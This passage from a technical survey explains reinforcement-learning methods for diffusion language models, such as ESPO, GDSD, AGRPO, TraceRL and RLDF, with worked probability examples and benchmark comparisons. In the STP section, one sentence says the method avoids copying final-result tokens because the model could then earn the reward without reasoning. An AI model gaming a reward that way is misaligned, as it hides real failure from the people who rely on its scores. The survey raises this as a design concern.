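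Each log-ratio compares the current model with a frozen reference model, β scales the log-ratios, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the current model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference does. Each pair of answers requires four log-probabilities, and LLaDA 1.5 estimates each with the ELBO.

Its method, VRPO, reduces the variance of the probability estimates by using more masked copies, a separate noise level for each copy, and the same masks for the current and reference models. Ma and colleagues report gains from 49.4% to 52.4% on HumanEval and from 41.0% to 42.8% on MBPP. The masking techniques can also be used directly in training with rollouts.

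Rojas and colleagues found that most of the noise in the estimate comes from choosing the noise level at random, so their algorithm, GDPO, uses a few fixed levels and randomises only which tokens to hide at each one. Good levels can be chosen by numerical integration. A standard two-point rule, for example, hides about 21% of the tokens in one copy and 79% in the other, and weights both equally. For "A B", the average loss is a straight line in the noise level, so even a single level of 0.5 gives the exact ELBO once the result is averaged over masks. Rojas and colleagues found that GDPO consistently improved on the starting model and beat diffu-GRPO on most maths, reasoning and coding benchmarks.

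BGPO aims to reduce the memory needed for training. A ratio estimated from 16 masked copies is the exponential of an average over all 16, so ordinary training software keeps every copy's intermediate results until it has computed the whole ratio. According to Ma and colleagues, BGPO replaces the objective with a lower bound that keeps memory use constant as the number of copies grows. If the bound is a plain sum over copies, the software can process one copy, store its contribution to the gradient and free the memory before processing the next.

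### STP: changing the rollouts

Liu and colleagues changed how the model generates rollouts. Their method, STP, copies 5% of an answer's tokens from one of the model's earlier answers and lets the model write the rest. It doesn't copy tokens from the final result, because the model could then earn the reward without reasoning. When only 5% of the text is still masked, STP fills all the remaining positions in one step. The next table gives accuracy and training time on LLaDA.

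| Method | MATH | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8% | 77.8% | 16.8% |
| Diffu-GRPO | 32.8%, 31.5 hours | 80.2%, 40.7 hours | 25.4%, 40.9 hours |
| GRPO with the ELBO | 34.2%, 35.0 hours | 80.5%, 45.3 hours | 36.3%, 45.7 hours |
| STP | 36.2%, 27.4 hours | 81.0%, 40.1 hours | 66.0%, 39.5 hours |

The two middle rows are useful for comparing the estimates because the same team ran both experiments. The ELBO did better on all three tasks, but by a wide margin only on Countdown. It also took 11 to 12% longer.

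Liu and colleagues attribute STP's advantage to lower variance in the ELBO. They measured lower variance during training, but their proof relies on the estimate leaving out the copied tokens. Removing 5% of the terms should reduce the noise from random masks by only about 5%. The proof predicts no reduction from shortening the ending, yet that change alone gave the best MATH result, 36.6%. The jump on Countdown therefore probably has another cause, such as the copied tokens leading the model to solutions it would rarely have found without them.

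### ESPO: the whole text as one action

GRPO with the ELBO can still compute a ratio for each token. The ELBO is a sum with one contribution per token, and UniGRPO, an early method from 2025, exponentiated each contribution and treated the result as that token's probability.

In an autoregressive model, the ratio for token 5 compares two probabilities of the same choice in the same context. In a diffusion model, a token's contribution is an average over different contexts. In "A B", the network gives A a probability of 0.6 when B is hidden and 0.9 when B is visible, so the contribution of A is the average of ln 0.6 and ln 0.9. This corresponds to a probability of 0.735, which the network never gives A. Only the sum of the contributions has a clear meaning, as a lower bound on the log-probability of the text. If tokens are clipped one by one, the ratio for A may be cut back while the ratio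 for B is not, and their product then no longer describes a change in the bound.

ESPO, from December 2025, therefore treats the whole answer as a single action with a single ratio:

ρ = exp( ELBO under the current model − ELBO under the old model )

The answer's advantage multiplies this one number. The ratio needs rescaling for long answers. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the ratio for the text is about 7.3, far outside any reasonable clipping range. Dividing the difference in the exponent by the number of tokens brings the ratio back to 1.01.

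Tang and colleagues compiled results for *GDSD* in which ESPO averaged 81.0% on Countdown, compared with 48.2% for UniGRPO and 33.9% for diffu-GRPO. The gap was much smaller on the maths benchmark GSM8K, where ESPO scored 82.4% and UniGRPO 80.0%. These results are consistent with the argument against token ratios, but they come from several papers with different settings, so they do not isolate the effect of token ratios.

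Because ESPO uses one ratio and one advantage per answer, its update treats every token alike and can't give more credit to the part of a long solution that earned the reward.

### The sign problem

Raising the ELBO is safe for a correct answer because the true probability can never be lower than this bound, so a higher bound guarantees a higher minimum. For a wrong answer, the update lowers the bound, but this doesn't guarantee a lower true probability, because the gap between the two can widen instead.

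Suppose "A B" is a wrong answer, and an update changes two of the network's predictions. The probability of B falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when A is visible, but rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when both positions are masked.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Left slot first | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Right slot first | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| True probability in random order | 0.33 | 0.345 |
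| ELBO, as a probability | 0.329 | 0.194 |
| An upper bound | 0.331 | 0.447 |

The answer has become slightly more likely, although the 41% fall in the ELBO makes it appear that training suppressed it. A gradient step on the ELBO pushes all the predictions down, so the rise from 0.4 to 0.7 would have to be a side effect of changing shared weights.

The bound can also mislead when only one probability changes. If the 0.5 falls to 0.001 and the others stay the same, the ELBO drops from 0.329 to 0.015. The true probability falls only to 0.18, because the model can still write the answer by filling the right slot first. Gradients encourage this pattern because the gradient on the network's raw score for a token is proportional to one minus the token's probability. It is therefore largest for tokens that are already unlikely and smallest for the confident predictions that produce most of the wrong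 answers.

SPG, from October 2025, raises the lower bound for answers with a positive advantage and lowers an upper bound for those with a negative one, which forces the true probability below that upper bound. The upper bound in the table is the root mean square of the two orders' probabilities, which is never less than their average and is easy to check by hand. It rises from 0.331 to 0.447, so training that minimised it would work against the update that the ELBO favours.

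SPG also hides tokens block by block when it estimates the bounds, which makes the masked copies more like the partly finished texts that a block-wise sampler produces. In the figures from *GDSD*, SPG averaged 84.2% on GSM8K, against 82.4% for ESPO, but only 69.9% on Countdown, against 81.0%. These mixed results suggest that the sign problem is not the main obstacle. Both of SPG's bounds also apply to the probability of generating the answer in random order, which may differ from the probability that a confidence-based sampler generates it.

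### Why training collapses

Reinforcement learning on diffusion language models sometimes improves the reward for hundreds of updates and then ruins the model. Three methods from 2026 address this problem, based on different explanations of its cause.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (StableDRL) attributes instability to a loop in which noisy importance ratios produce sudden large gradients, which move the model far from the one that generated the rollouts and make the next ratios noisier still. The noise grows because sharing masks between the two models cancels less of it as the models move apart.

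GRPO's clipping limits the effect of a large ratio only when the advantage is positive. Suppose noise inflates the ratio to 20. For a correct answer with advantage +1.73, GRPO takes the smaller of the unclipped value, 34.6, and the clipped value, 2.08, so the noise does no harm. For a wrong answer with advantage −0.58, the two values are −11.6 and −0.70, so GRPO takes −11.6. This lets an autoregressive model correct a bad token that really has become more likely. In a diffusion model, however, the ratio of 20 may come only from the random choice of masks, and the large correction is then unwarranted.

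StableDRL removes the exception and clips every ratio. It also uses self-normalisation, which in its standard form divides by the sum of the ratios instead of the number of answers. With seven ratios of 1 and one of 20, dividing by 8 gives the outlier a weight of 2.5, while dividing by their sum, 27, gives it 0.74. Self-normalised weights always add up to 1, so a bad batch of estimates cannot increase the size of the whole update.

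RSPO also starts from noisy estimates, which Ma and colleagues say it calibrates against target ratios implied by the rewards. The exact solution behind wd1 shows how a reward can imply a ratio, since it changes the probability of an answer with advantage A by a factor proportional to exp(ψA). If an answer has a target ratio of 0.8 but an estimated ratio of 20, the estimate is more likely to reflect an error than a real change.

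In *GDSD*, by contrast, Tang and colleagues blame the ratio itself. They argue that even a noise-free ratio would make the wrong correction, because the ELBO does not match the sampler. They cite earlier work in which mismatches as small as rounding errors caused collapse.

Varying the number of masked copies could help distinguish the two explanations, because averaging over more copies reduces the noise but does not change the mismatch. If runs with 64 copies were stable where runs with 4 collapsed, noise would be the better explanation. GDSD's success does not show which explanation is right, because its loss removes both the mismatched ratio and the exponential that amplifies noise.

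### Training towards a target: GDSD, DMPO and LFPO

GDSD turns reinforcement learning into distillation, with an improved copy of the old model as the teacher. It hides part of a finished answer at random, runs the current and old models on the same masked copy, and adds up the log-probabilities that each gives to the hidden tokens. The loss is

( log p under the current model − log p under the old model − ψA )²

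with a second squared term that keeps the model near the reference. With ψ = 1, a correct answer with A = 0.75 has a target factor of exp(0.75), or about 2.1. The loss pulls the probability of its hidden tokens up until it is 2.1 times what it was under the old model. A wrong answer with A = −0.25 has a target factor of 0.78.

The formula still compares two models, but the comparison is exact for each masked copy because the network draws hidden tokens independently given the visible ones. The difference is also squared, not exponentiated. GDSD's target is finite, so its push on the model weakens as the model approaches the target and reverses if the model overshoots. wd1's penalty on a wrong answer would keep pushing the model for as long as training reused the batch.

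The simple target can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. If "A B" is correct and the copy hides only B, the old probability is 0.5, and multiplying it by about 2.1 gives 1.06. A proper teacher would divide by a constant to make its probabilities add up to 1, but computing the constant requires the reward of every possible completion. One version of GDSD ignores the constant. Another subtracts, at each position, the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary, which cancels the constant and leaves centred scores with no upper limit.

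On Dream, centring raised average accuracy from 81.3% to 91.4% on Sudoku and from 67.5% to 83.5% on Countdown, while ESPO scored 71.8% on Sudoku and 66.8% on Countdown. On LLaDA, centring helped on Sudoku but hurt on Countdown. GDSD's lead over the best earlier method on maths with LLaDA was small, at 85.4% against SPG's 84.2% on GSM8K and 40.6% against ESPO's 39.5% on MATH500. Tang and colleagues took some of the competing figures from other papers. GDSD also had smoother reward curves, which are more direct evidence about stability than the accuracy scores.

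DMPO (October 2025) aims at the same kind of improved distribution but measures distance differently, minimising the KL divergence from that distribution to the current model. This reduces to the usual fill-in-the-blank loss with each answer weighted by exp(ψA), as in wd1 before its second set of weights is added. Tang and colleagues point out that when ψ is large, answers with a negative advantage get almost no weight, so the model learns little from its failures, which make up most rollouts in a hard task. DMPO averaged 77.0% on Countdown but only 25.6% on Sudoku.

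LFPO (March 2026) borrows from flow matching, a method related to diffusion that trains a network on continuous data to predict the direction from noise towards a real sample. Ma and colleagues say LFPO applies this idea to tokens and adjusts the network's raw scores directly, without estimating likelihood. They tested it on LLaDA, Dream and DiffuCoder. The best results were 75.6% on HumanEval and 81.6% on MBPP, slightly above those of coupled-GRPO.

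All three methods can learn from answers that another sampler generated, so they do not need a ratio to correct for the difference. Some mismatch remains because GDSD and DMPO still train on random masks. Better predictions on those masks improve the finished text only to the extent that they carry over to the masks the sampler creates.

### What the estimates save, and what they leave out

For 8 rollouts of 256 tokens each, the one-pass estimate takes 8 forward passes per model and an ELBO with four masked copies takes 32, compared with 2,048 for scoring every recorded step. Training time falls proportionally less than the number of passes, because the model also has to generate the rollouts, which no method in this family avoids. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, replacing the ELBO with a single pass cut total time by only about a tenth. Once an estimate needs just a few passes, speeding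 up generation matters more than reducing the passes further.

The drawback is that the update cannot depend on how the model reached its answer. Suppose one rollout guesses "12" and then fills in the derivation, while another fills in the derivation first. If both end in the same text, they receive the same advantage and the same expected update. Training can make that text more likely, but it cannot directly teach the model to leave the result until last. It can still change the order indirectly, because a confidence-based sampler uses the network's confidence to choose which positions to fill next. After coupled-GRPO, DiffuCoder's decoding was less strictly left to right, and halving the number of steps reduced its accuracy less than before.

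The limit is clearer when the reward favours speed. Suppose the model writes the same correct answer twice, once in 8 steps and once in 64, and the faster run gets the higher reward. If the group has no other rollouts, the two copies get equal and opposite advantages. Each advantage multiplies the gradient of the text's estimated log-probability. If both estimates use the same masks, the gradients are identical, so the two updates cancel and the model learns nothing about speed.

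## Reinforcement learning on the recorded denoising steps

If the training software records the denoising steps that produced each rollout, the policy gradient can be computed from the choices the sampler made at those steps, without the likelihood of the whole sequence. Two rollouts that reach the same text through different steps can then receive different updates.

### One decision per denoising step

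*Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as a Markov decision process, the standard framework in reinforcement learning for a series of choices. The state is the prompt plus the partly finished text. The action is the set of tokens the model fills in during one denoising step. Together, the state and action determine the next state. The reward is 0 until the text is complete and the checking program scores it.

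At step 2 of the earlier car example, the state is the prompt plus "□ □ □ □ □ □ hours .", and the action is to write "km" in the fourth slot and "3" in the sixth. The model draws the two tokens independently, so the action has probability 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.83.

The expected reward is a sum over finished texts of probability times reward. Each text's probability is itself a sum over the trajectories that end in it. All of those trajectories earn the same reward, so the two sums merge into one:

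expected reward = sum over trajectories τ of { p(τ) · r(final text of τ) }

The policy-gradient argument for whole answers then applies to trajectories. Because p(τ) is a product over steps, its logarithm is a sum:

gradient = average over rollouts of { r · sum over steps t of gradient of log p(action t | state t) }

The sequence likelihood is no longer needed, and sampling rollouts accounts for the sum over routes. The text "A B" illustrates this. Suppose it earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the sampler picks the order by coin toss. The expected reward is then the likelihood of "A B", 0.33, of which the left-first route contributes ½ × 0.6 × 0.5. Raising p(B | A) from 0.5 increases the expected reward at a rate of ½ × 0.6 = 0.30. Sampling gives the same rate on average without using the 0.33, because the left-first trajectory occurs 15% of the time and the derivative of log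 p(B | A) at 0.5 is 2, which gives 0.15 × 2 = 0.30.

As before, training replaces the reward with an advantage. All the steps of a rollout can share one advantage, as in GRPO, or each step can have its own.

An action also includes a choice of positions, which most of these methods leave out of the gradient. As with the importance ratio, this omission doesn't matter if the sampler picks positions at random, independently of the network. If the sampler always picks the most confident positions, a tiny change in the weights almost never changes which ones it picks, so the missing term is zero. A real update can still swap two positions of similar confidence, but the gradient doesn't account for this. If the sampler draws positions at random with probabilities based on the network's confidence, the missing term is not zero, and leaving it out biases the update. Kunde and colleagues treat the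 positions as fixed, arguing that making a chosen token more likely also makes the sampler more likely to choose its position again. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds the missing term instead.

### What it costs to score every step

Each term in the sum needs its own forward pass, as with trajectory likelihood. The table is for an answer of 256 tokens. Its last two columns give the computation, in forward passes, for generating one answer and making one update from it. A pass with gradients counts as three plain passes, a common rule of thumb.

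| Denoising steps | Tokens filled per step | Passes to score 8 rollouts | Total per answer, every step scored | Total per answer, one-pass estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 259 |
| 128 | 2 | 1,024 | 512 | 131 |
| 12 | about 21 | 96 | 48 | 15 |

Scoring every step therefore brings the total compute to four times that of generation alone, however many steps there are. In practice the ratio is often higher, because caching speeds up generation more than it speeds up training. Memory is less of a problem, because the loss is a plain sum and the software can process one step at a time, as BGPO does with masked copies.

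DiffusionGemma takes about 12 steps to generate 256 tokens, and exact scoring is practical at that number. Most open-source models lose accuracy with so few steps, so researchers usually train on trajectories of 100 steps or more and look for ways to score fewer of them. DDPO, an earlier method for image generators, also treats denoising as a series of decisions. Kunde and colleagues point out that scoring every step is feasible for image models because they are much smaller.

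### AGRPO: a random sample of steps

*Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (Zhan, 2025) introduced Amortized Group Relative Policy Optimization (AGRPO), which scores a random selection of steps. Suppose a trajectory has four steps that contribute 2, 0, 1 and 5 to one component of the gradient, for a total of 8. Scoring one step at random and multiplying its contribution by four gives 8, 0, 4 or 20. These average 8, so the estimate is unbiased, but a single draw can be far off.

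Uneven sampling can reduce this noise without adding bias if the program divides each step's contribution by the chance of picking that step. If it picks the last step half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the possible results are 12, 0, 6 and 10, and the average is still 8. AGRPO's released code favours steps with high entropy and spreads its samples evenly over the trajectory. It also skips the steps at the end that only write end-of-text tokens.

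Scoring a few steps per rollout seems to be enough. In *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, Singh and Belilovsky (2026) varied the number of scored steps while training LLaDA with PACT, a related method, on 128-step trajectories. They found no clear difference in GSM8K accuracy, which was 88.4%, 89.1%, 88.6% and 89.4% with 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps scored. Time per batch rose from 32.8 to 92.0 seconds. The four timings fit a fixed time of about 24 seconds plus 1.06 seconds per scored step, so scoring all 128 would take roughly 160 seconds. They explain that the steps of one rollout overlap heavily and share a single reward. Most of the noise therefore comes from differences between rollouts, and scoring more steps in each one cannot remove it.

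AGRPO's published gains over LLaDA are large, but a rerun by Singh and Belilovsky with the released code reproduced only some of them:

| Task | Gain in Zhan, points | Rerun: before | Rerun: after | Rerun: gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +9.9 | 79.2% | 85.1% | +5.9 |
| MATH500 | +4.6 | 32.4% | 37.2% | +4.8 |
| Countdown | +59.4 | 24.2% | 42.2% | +18.0 |
| Sudoku | +69.7 | 26.9% | 83.2% | +56.3 |

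The largest discrepancy is on Countdown. An early version of Zhan's paper gives 40.0% for answers of 256 tokens, close to the rerun's result, while the current version gives 79.7%. Singh and Belilovsky could not find the reason. Both papers also report whichever of several checkpoints scored best on the test set, a common practice in this literature that slightly inflates every method's score.

With its released settings, AGRPO trains the model using a different sampler from the one behind its benchmark scores, which complicates the idea that it trains the model as people will use it. The training rollouts fill positions in random order within blocks of 12 tokens. Because a random order leaves no position term to ignore, the gradient is faithful to that sampler. But Zhan's evaluation, which the rerun copied, fills the most confident positions first, in blocks of 32.

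### d2 and TraceRL: merging neighbouring steps

The main method in *d2*, called StepMerge, cuts a trajectory of T steps into N equal segments. It runs the network once per segment, on the state at the segment's start, and uses that run to score every token filled in during that segment. For the sentence about the car, which took four steps, the exact trajectory likelihood is 0.44. With two segments, the run on the blank text scores "km" and "3" as well as "hours" and the full stop. This lowers the probability of "km" from 0.90 to 0.70 and that of "3" from 0.92 to 0.65. When the second segment is scored the same way, the estimated likelihood is 0.12. With only one segment, it is below 0.012.

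A single segment is the one-pass estimate of diffu-GRPO, and as many segments as steps gives the exact likelihood. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the error in between:

error ≤ L · log(T/N + 1) + L · ε

Here L is the number of tokens, and ε limits how much the network's predictions can change within a segment. The bound falls as N grows, but it is loose. With 256 tokens and N = T, the true error is zero, but the first term alone is 177 in natural-log units.

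They trained LLaDA without example solutions, using six rollouts per question and two tokens per step. Accuracy rose from 75.7% to 85.0% on GSM8K, from 35.4% to 41.6% on MATH500, from 19.9% to 56.6% on Countdown and from 11.8% to 91.9% on Sudoku. These scores are slightly above d1's published results on the two maths tests and well above them on Countdown and Sudoku.

*Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TraceRL, which uses nearly the same approximation as StepMerge. TraceRL fixes the number of neighbouring steps in each group, s, while StepMerge fixes the number of groups, N. With 128 steps, s = 8 and N = 16 produce the same groups. Unlike StepMerge, TraceRL averages the loss over the tokens in each group before adding the groups together, so a token counts for less when many others share its group.

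TraceRL needs far less compute on block-wise models, because each prediction depends only on the finished earlier blocks and the current state of its own block. One run can therefore score the first step of every block, another the second step, and so on. SDAR, the model in most of the TraceRL experiments, uses blocks of four tokens, so a 256-token answer needs at most four such runs, even without merging.

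TraceRL can also train a second diffusion model as a value network, a component GRPO was designed to avoid. At the default settings, the advantage of a choice is the final reward minus the value network's prediction. If the network predicts 0.7 for a half-written solution that turns out to be correct and earns a reward of 1, the choice made at that point has an advantage of 0.3. Subtracting the prediction reduces noise, and it doesn't change the average gradient because the prediction depends only on what the model had written before the choice. On maths problems with the 4-billion-parameter SDAR, the value network made training fluctuate less. The 8-billion-parameter version was trained without one.

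On MATH500, TraceRL raised the smaller SDAR from 70.2% to 75.6%. It also works on models with full attention. A coding version of Dream learned faster on coding problems with TraceRL at s = 8 than with random or complementary masks, and it reached 25.0% on LiveCodeBench-V2, a set of programming problems.

### One pass for a whole trajectory

Merging steps is unnecessary if one run of the model can reproduce every stage of generation. The packed sequence described earlier makes this possible for models that generate text under the same attention restrictions, which is called any-order decoding. Standard LLaDA does not support any-order decoding, so Wang and colleagues tested their one-pass method, d2-AnyOrder, on three models built or retrained to support it.

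On a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, d2-AnyOrder raised GSM8K accuracy from 62% to 67%, while diffu-GRPO reached 63% with the same computation. On a retrained LLaDA, d2-AnyOrder improved steadily, while diffu-GRPO barely improved. The third model, Eso-LM, has only 190 million parameters and was trained to write toxic text, scored by a classifier whose maximum is close to 0. Its score started at −9.2 and rose to −0.7 with d2-AnyOrder, −1.5 with StepMerge using eight segments, and −8.6 with DDPO.

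*dTRPO* (2026) also uses a single pass but does not require a special model. It masks part of the finished text again and runs the network once on the result. The loss compares the current model with a reference model. dTRPO proves that, under this kind of regularisation, the probability ratio of the newly filled tokens is an unbiased estimate of the ratio for the intermediate states, so training can ignore everything else about a step. Estimating the full trajectory in one pass makes dTRPO similar to the ELBO methods, which also mask finished texts again.

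dTRPO trains offline on a fixed collection of answers and generates no rollouts. On diffusion models with 7 billion parameters, it reports gains of up to 9.6% on science and maths tasks, 4.3% on coding and 3.0% on following instructions. Because the answers are fixed, they cannot expose the model to mistakes it starts making during training.

### RLDF: recorded states, finished answers

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*, keep the recorded states but change which tokens the network is trained on at each one. The sampler may have filled in only one or two tokens at a recorded state, but their method, RLDF, trains the network on the final tokens at all the positions that were still masked. At step 2 of the car example, the model wrote "km" and "3". RLDF would train on those two tokens and also on "It", "travels", "60" and "in".

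The network often gives some of those later tokens almost no probability, and their gradients can outweigh the rest. RLDF therefore drops any token with a probability below 0.2. Over the first 100 training steps, the average gradient size was 8.14 with this filter and 3,232 without it. Even with the filter, about 13% of the answer's tokens contributed to the loss, compared with 2% when the network trained only on the tokens the sampler filled in next.

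RLDF scores 16 steps per rollout, which takes about as much computation as generating the rollouts. It is more likely to draw steps where the model was unsure. At a temperature of 1, a step that wrote one token at 50% probability is 1.9 times as likely to be drawn as a step that wrote one at 95%. He et al. found that most tokens have a probability above 90% when the model fills them in. The uncertain ones are often connecting words in maths and instruction verbs in code, which can change the direction of a solution.

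### Which updates are unbiased

Even the full sum over steps gives the exact policy gradient only for the first update from a batch. After that, the importance ratio corrects for the change in each action's probability, but not for the change in the probability of reaching the state where the model took that action. GRPO has the same limitation with autoregressive models, and its division by the standard deviation also gives some prompts more weight than others. The table leaves out these shared distortions and shows whether each method adds its own.

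| Method | Passes for a 128-step answer | Is the estimate unbiased? |
|---|---|---|
| Every step scored | 128 | Yes, if the gradient includes any effect of the weights on the choice of positions |
| AGRPO | One per sampled step | Yes, on the same condition, if each step is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection |
| d2 StepMerge | N, usually 16 | Only when N equals the number of steps |
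| d2-AnyOrder | 1, on a sequence twice as long | Yes, on the same condition about positions, if the model also generated the text with any-order decoding |
| TraceRL | 128/s, or far fewer for block-wise models | Only with s = 1 and the same number of tokens in every step |
| dTRPO | 1 | Proved for the ratio of newly filled tokens, with regularisation towards a reference model |
| RLDF | 16 | No: it trains on tokens the model had not yet chosen, drops unlikely ones and favours uncertain steps |

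Kunde and colleagues accept a different bias by scoring only the steps with the highest entropy and never correcting for the rest. In the example with contributions of 2, 0, 1 and 5, the estimate could always be 5 instead of 8. The omitted terms should usually be smaller, because the gradient is close to zero for a token to which the network gave a probability near 1.

### Does matching the sampler matter?

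The cleanest test is a supervised training experiment in the TraceRL paper that keeps the texts the same and changes only the masks. Wang and colleagues trained Dream on 2,000 solutions written by Qwen2.5 models, using three kinds of masks and the same amount of computation for each. Accuracy on MATH500 was 45.1% with random masks over the whole answer, 52.6% with random masks within one block at a time and all the earlier text visible, and 54.4% with masks that followed the order in which Dream itself would have filled in the solutions.

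Most of the benefit therefore came from working through the text from left to right. Following the model's own order added 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error for a test of 500 problems. In the same comparison on SDAR, scores were 71.3% with the model's own order and 70.4% with random masks within blocks. In reinforcement learning on SDAR, TraceRL's training curves were above those for random and complementary masks, even though a block of four tokens leaves little room for the order to differ.

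The experiments in *d2* show more clearly that a poor estimate hurts performance. StepMerge beat diffu-GRPO on all four reasoning tasks with the same total computation, even though diffu-GRPO's estimate needed less computation and so allowed more updates. On Sudoku, using few segments did not reliably work well, but 16 segments did about as well as 32 or 64. On Dream, StepMerge reached 91% on Sudoku and 80% on GSM8K, against 79% and 73% for diffu-GRPO. On code, the two methods scored almost the same with answers of 256 tokens, the length used in training. At 512 tokens, diffu-GRPO lowered LLaDA's HumanEval score from 37.8% to 34.8%, while StepMerge raised it to 40.9%.

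The toxicity experiment is weaker evidence that exact likelihoods help. It also held total computation fixed, and d2-AnyOrder needed one pass where StepMerge needed eight, so some of d2-AnyOrder's lead may come from making more updates.

He and colleagues compared several methods on two models, training with answers of 256 tokens. The figures below are for the same length.

| Method | Text the network sees in training | LLaDA, MATH500 | LLaDA, MBPP | Dream, MATH500 | Dream, MBPP |
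|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 36.4% | 36.6% | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| d1 | Fully masked answer | 36.8% | 39.2% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| ESPO | Random masks | 38.0% | 43.8% | 42.4% | 53.0% |
| Coupled-GRPO | Complementary random masks | 41.2% | 42.4% | 45.6% | 54.2% |
| TraceRL | Recorded states | 33.4% | 39.0% | 47.8% | 57.0% |
| RLDF | Recorded states | 43.8% | 44.6% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

TraceRL came second only to RLDF on Dream, but it made LLaDA worse at maths. A competitor ran these experiments, and TraceRL's own did not include LLaDA. Both methods use recorded states, so the states alone cannot explain the gap. At each state, RLDF trains on more than the tokens that the sampler filled in next. When He and colleagues restricted it to those tokens, the reward fell and training became less stable.

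The rerun by Singh and Belilovsky also gave mixed results. They trained wd1, which uses the one-pass estimate, for as many batches of rollouts as AGRPO and tested both in the same way. The two were close on GSM8K (84.4% for wd1, 85.1% for AGRPO) and MATH500 (38.6% and 37.2%). Wd1 scored higher on Countdown, with 60.9% against 42.2%, although Zhan's own figure of 79.7% for AGRPO would put AGRPO ahead. AGRPO scored higher on Sudoku, with 83.2% against 32.1%.

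Recorded steps outperform a single pass on a blank grid most consistently on Sudoku, but they are not essential even there. SPG, which draws random masks block by block and keeps no record of the trajectory, reports 94.0% on Sudoku with LLaDA. As in the supervised test on Dream, masks that roughly resemble the stages of generation seem to provide much of the benefit of recorded ones.

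## Deciding which steps and tokens earned the reward

Training on recorded denoising steps gives each step its own term in the update, but most of the methods described so far multiply every term by the same advantage. GRPO does this with autoregressive models too, but assigning credit is simpler there. A token in an autoregressive model can affect only the tokens after it, so its credit depends on how the text continues. A diffusion language model can write the last number of a solution before the calculation that leads to it. It can also write several tokens in one step, which makes their effects hard to separate, and many of its steps only fill in words that the existing text determines.

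### An answer written before its working

Suppose a problem says that there are 4 rows of 6 eggs and 5 break, and asks how many are left. The solution is "4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19". Before any of the solution is filled in, the model predicts that the last number is 24 with probability 0.35 and 19 with probability 0.25. Two of its eight sampled answers are correct, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, as in the earlier example. The table shows both correct rollouts and one wrong one, with invented probabilities in brackets.

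| Rollout | First choice | Later choices | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Last number: 19 (0.25) | Correct working | 1 | +1.73 |
| Working first | Product: 24 (0.60) | Last number: 19 (0.99) | 1 | +1.73 |
| Unlucky guess | Last number: 24 (0.35) | Correct working | 0 | −0.58 |

If training scores each token in the context where the model chose it, the push on the token's raw score is the advantage times one minus the token's probability. The lucky guess of 19 gets the largest push, 1.73 × 0.75 = 1.30. The product in the working-first rollout gets 1.73 × 0.40 = 0.69, and the 19 that follows from the product gets only 0.02. In the unlucky rollout, the update makes correct working less likely because a wrong number follows it.

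The shared advantage is still unbiased. Only the last number is checked, so guessing 19 more often would raise the average reward on this problem. Over enough rollouts, the correct working would also get the right credit. But rollouts take a lot of compute, and guessing 19 helps only on this problem, whereas multiplying before subtracting helps on others too.

Some remedies subtract a better baseline at each step, which can reduce noise in the gradient estimate without changing the goal. Others reward intermediate text or give some tokens more weight, which can change what the model learns.

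### Subtracting the reward of a draft

TraceRL trains a separate value network to provide a baseline for each step. Kunde and colleagues get one from the language model itself. At every step, the network's top choices for the missing tokens form a complete draft that the checker can score:

advantage of a step = reward of the final text − reward of the draft made just before the step

In the working-first rollout, the draft on the blank page ends in 24 and earns 0, so the step that writes the product has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1. Once the product is in place, the draft ends in 19 and earns 1, so the step that writes the 19 has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. The formula therefore credits the calculation in this rollout, but in the lucky-guess rollout it gives 1 to the guess and 0 to all the working.

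Training adds λ times this advantage to the reward, then subtracts the group's average. The drafts need no extra forward passes because the network already predicted them during generation, but the checker has to run on each one. As with TraceRL's value network, subtracting this baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, but only when training scores every step. A misleading draft may still add noise.

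In practice, Kunde and colleagues score only the K steps with the highest entropy, a choice they justify with a bound:

error from skipping steps ≤ B · (largest advantage) · (sum of the skipped steps' entropies)

Here B limits how strongly the network's raw scores respond to changes in the weights. The bound is smallest when training skips the steps with the lowest entropy, including those that only complete what is already determined. The bound may be loose, so these are not guaranteed to be the best steps to skip.

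With 48 hours of training on eight GPUs, scoring K = 8 steps gave 86.0% on GSM8K for 256-token answers, while K = 4 and K = 16 both gave 83.4%. K = 16 left time for only about 2,400 updates, compared with 3,600 for K = 8. For a fixed K, choosing steps by entropy worked better than spacing them evenly, which worked better than choosing them at random. The steps chosen by entropy came from the whole trajectory, with somewhat more from the middle. *Reasoning in Diffusion Large Language Models is Concentrated in Dynamic Confusion Zones* (2025) also argues that some steps matter more than others, and offers a selection rule that can be added to other training methods.

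High entropy measures how uncertain the model was, not whether its choice was useful. The lucky guess of 19 also had high entropy, so this rule could easily select it.

### Rewarding progress between drafts

In *MDPO*, He, Renz and colleagues (2025) reward the intermediate drafts. They observed that LLaDA sometimes reaches a correct answer in one draft and then replaces it with a wrong one, which they call over-denoising. When LLaDA generated 512 tokens as a single block, it solved 18.2% of MATH500. On another 9.8% of the problems, at least one of the 256 intermediate drafts was correct but the final answer was wrong. The corresponding figures for Countdown were 38.7% and 6.2%.

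MDPO gives each draft a score:

score = (its reward) − (reward of the previous draft) + (average reward of all later drafts)

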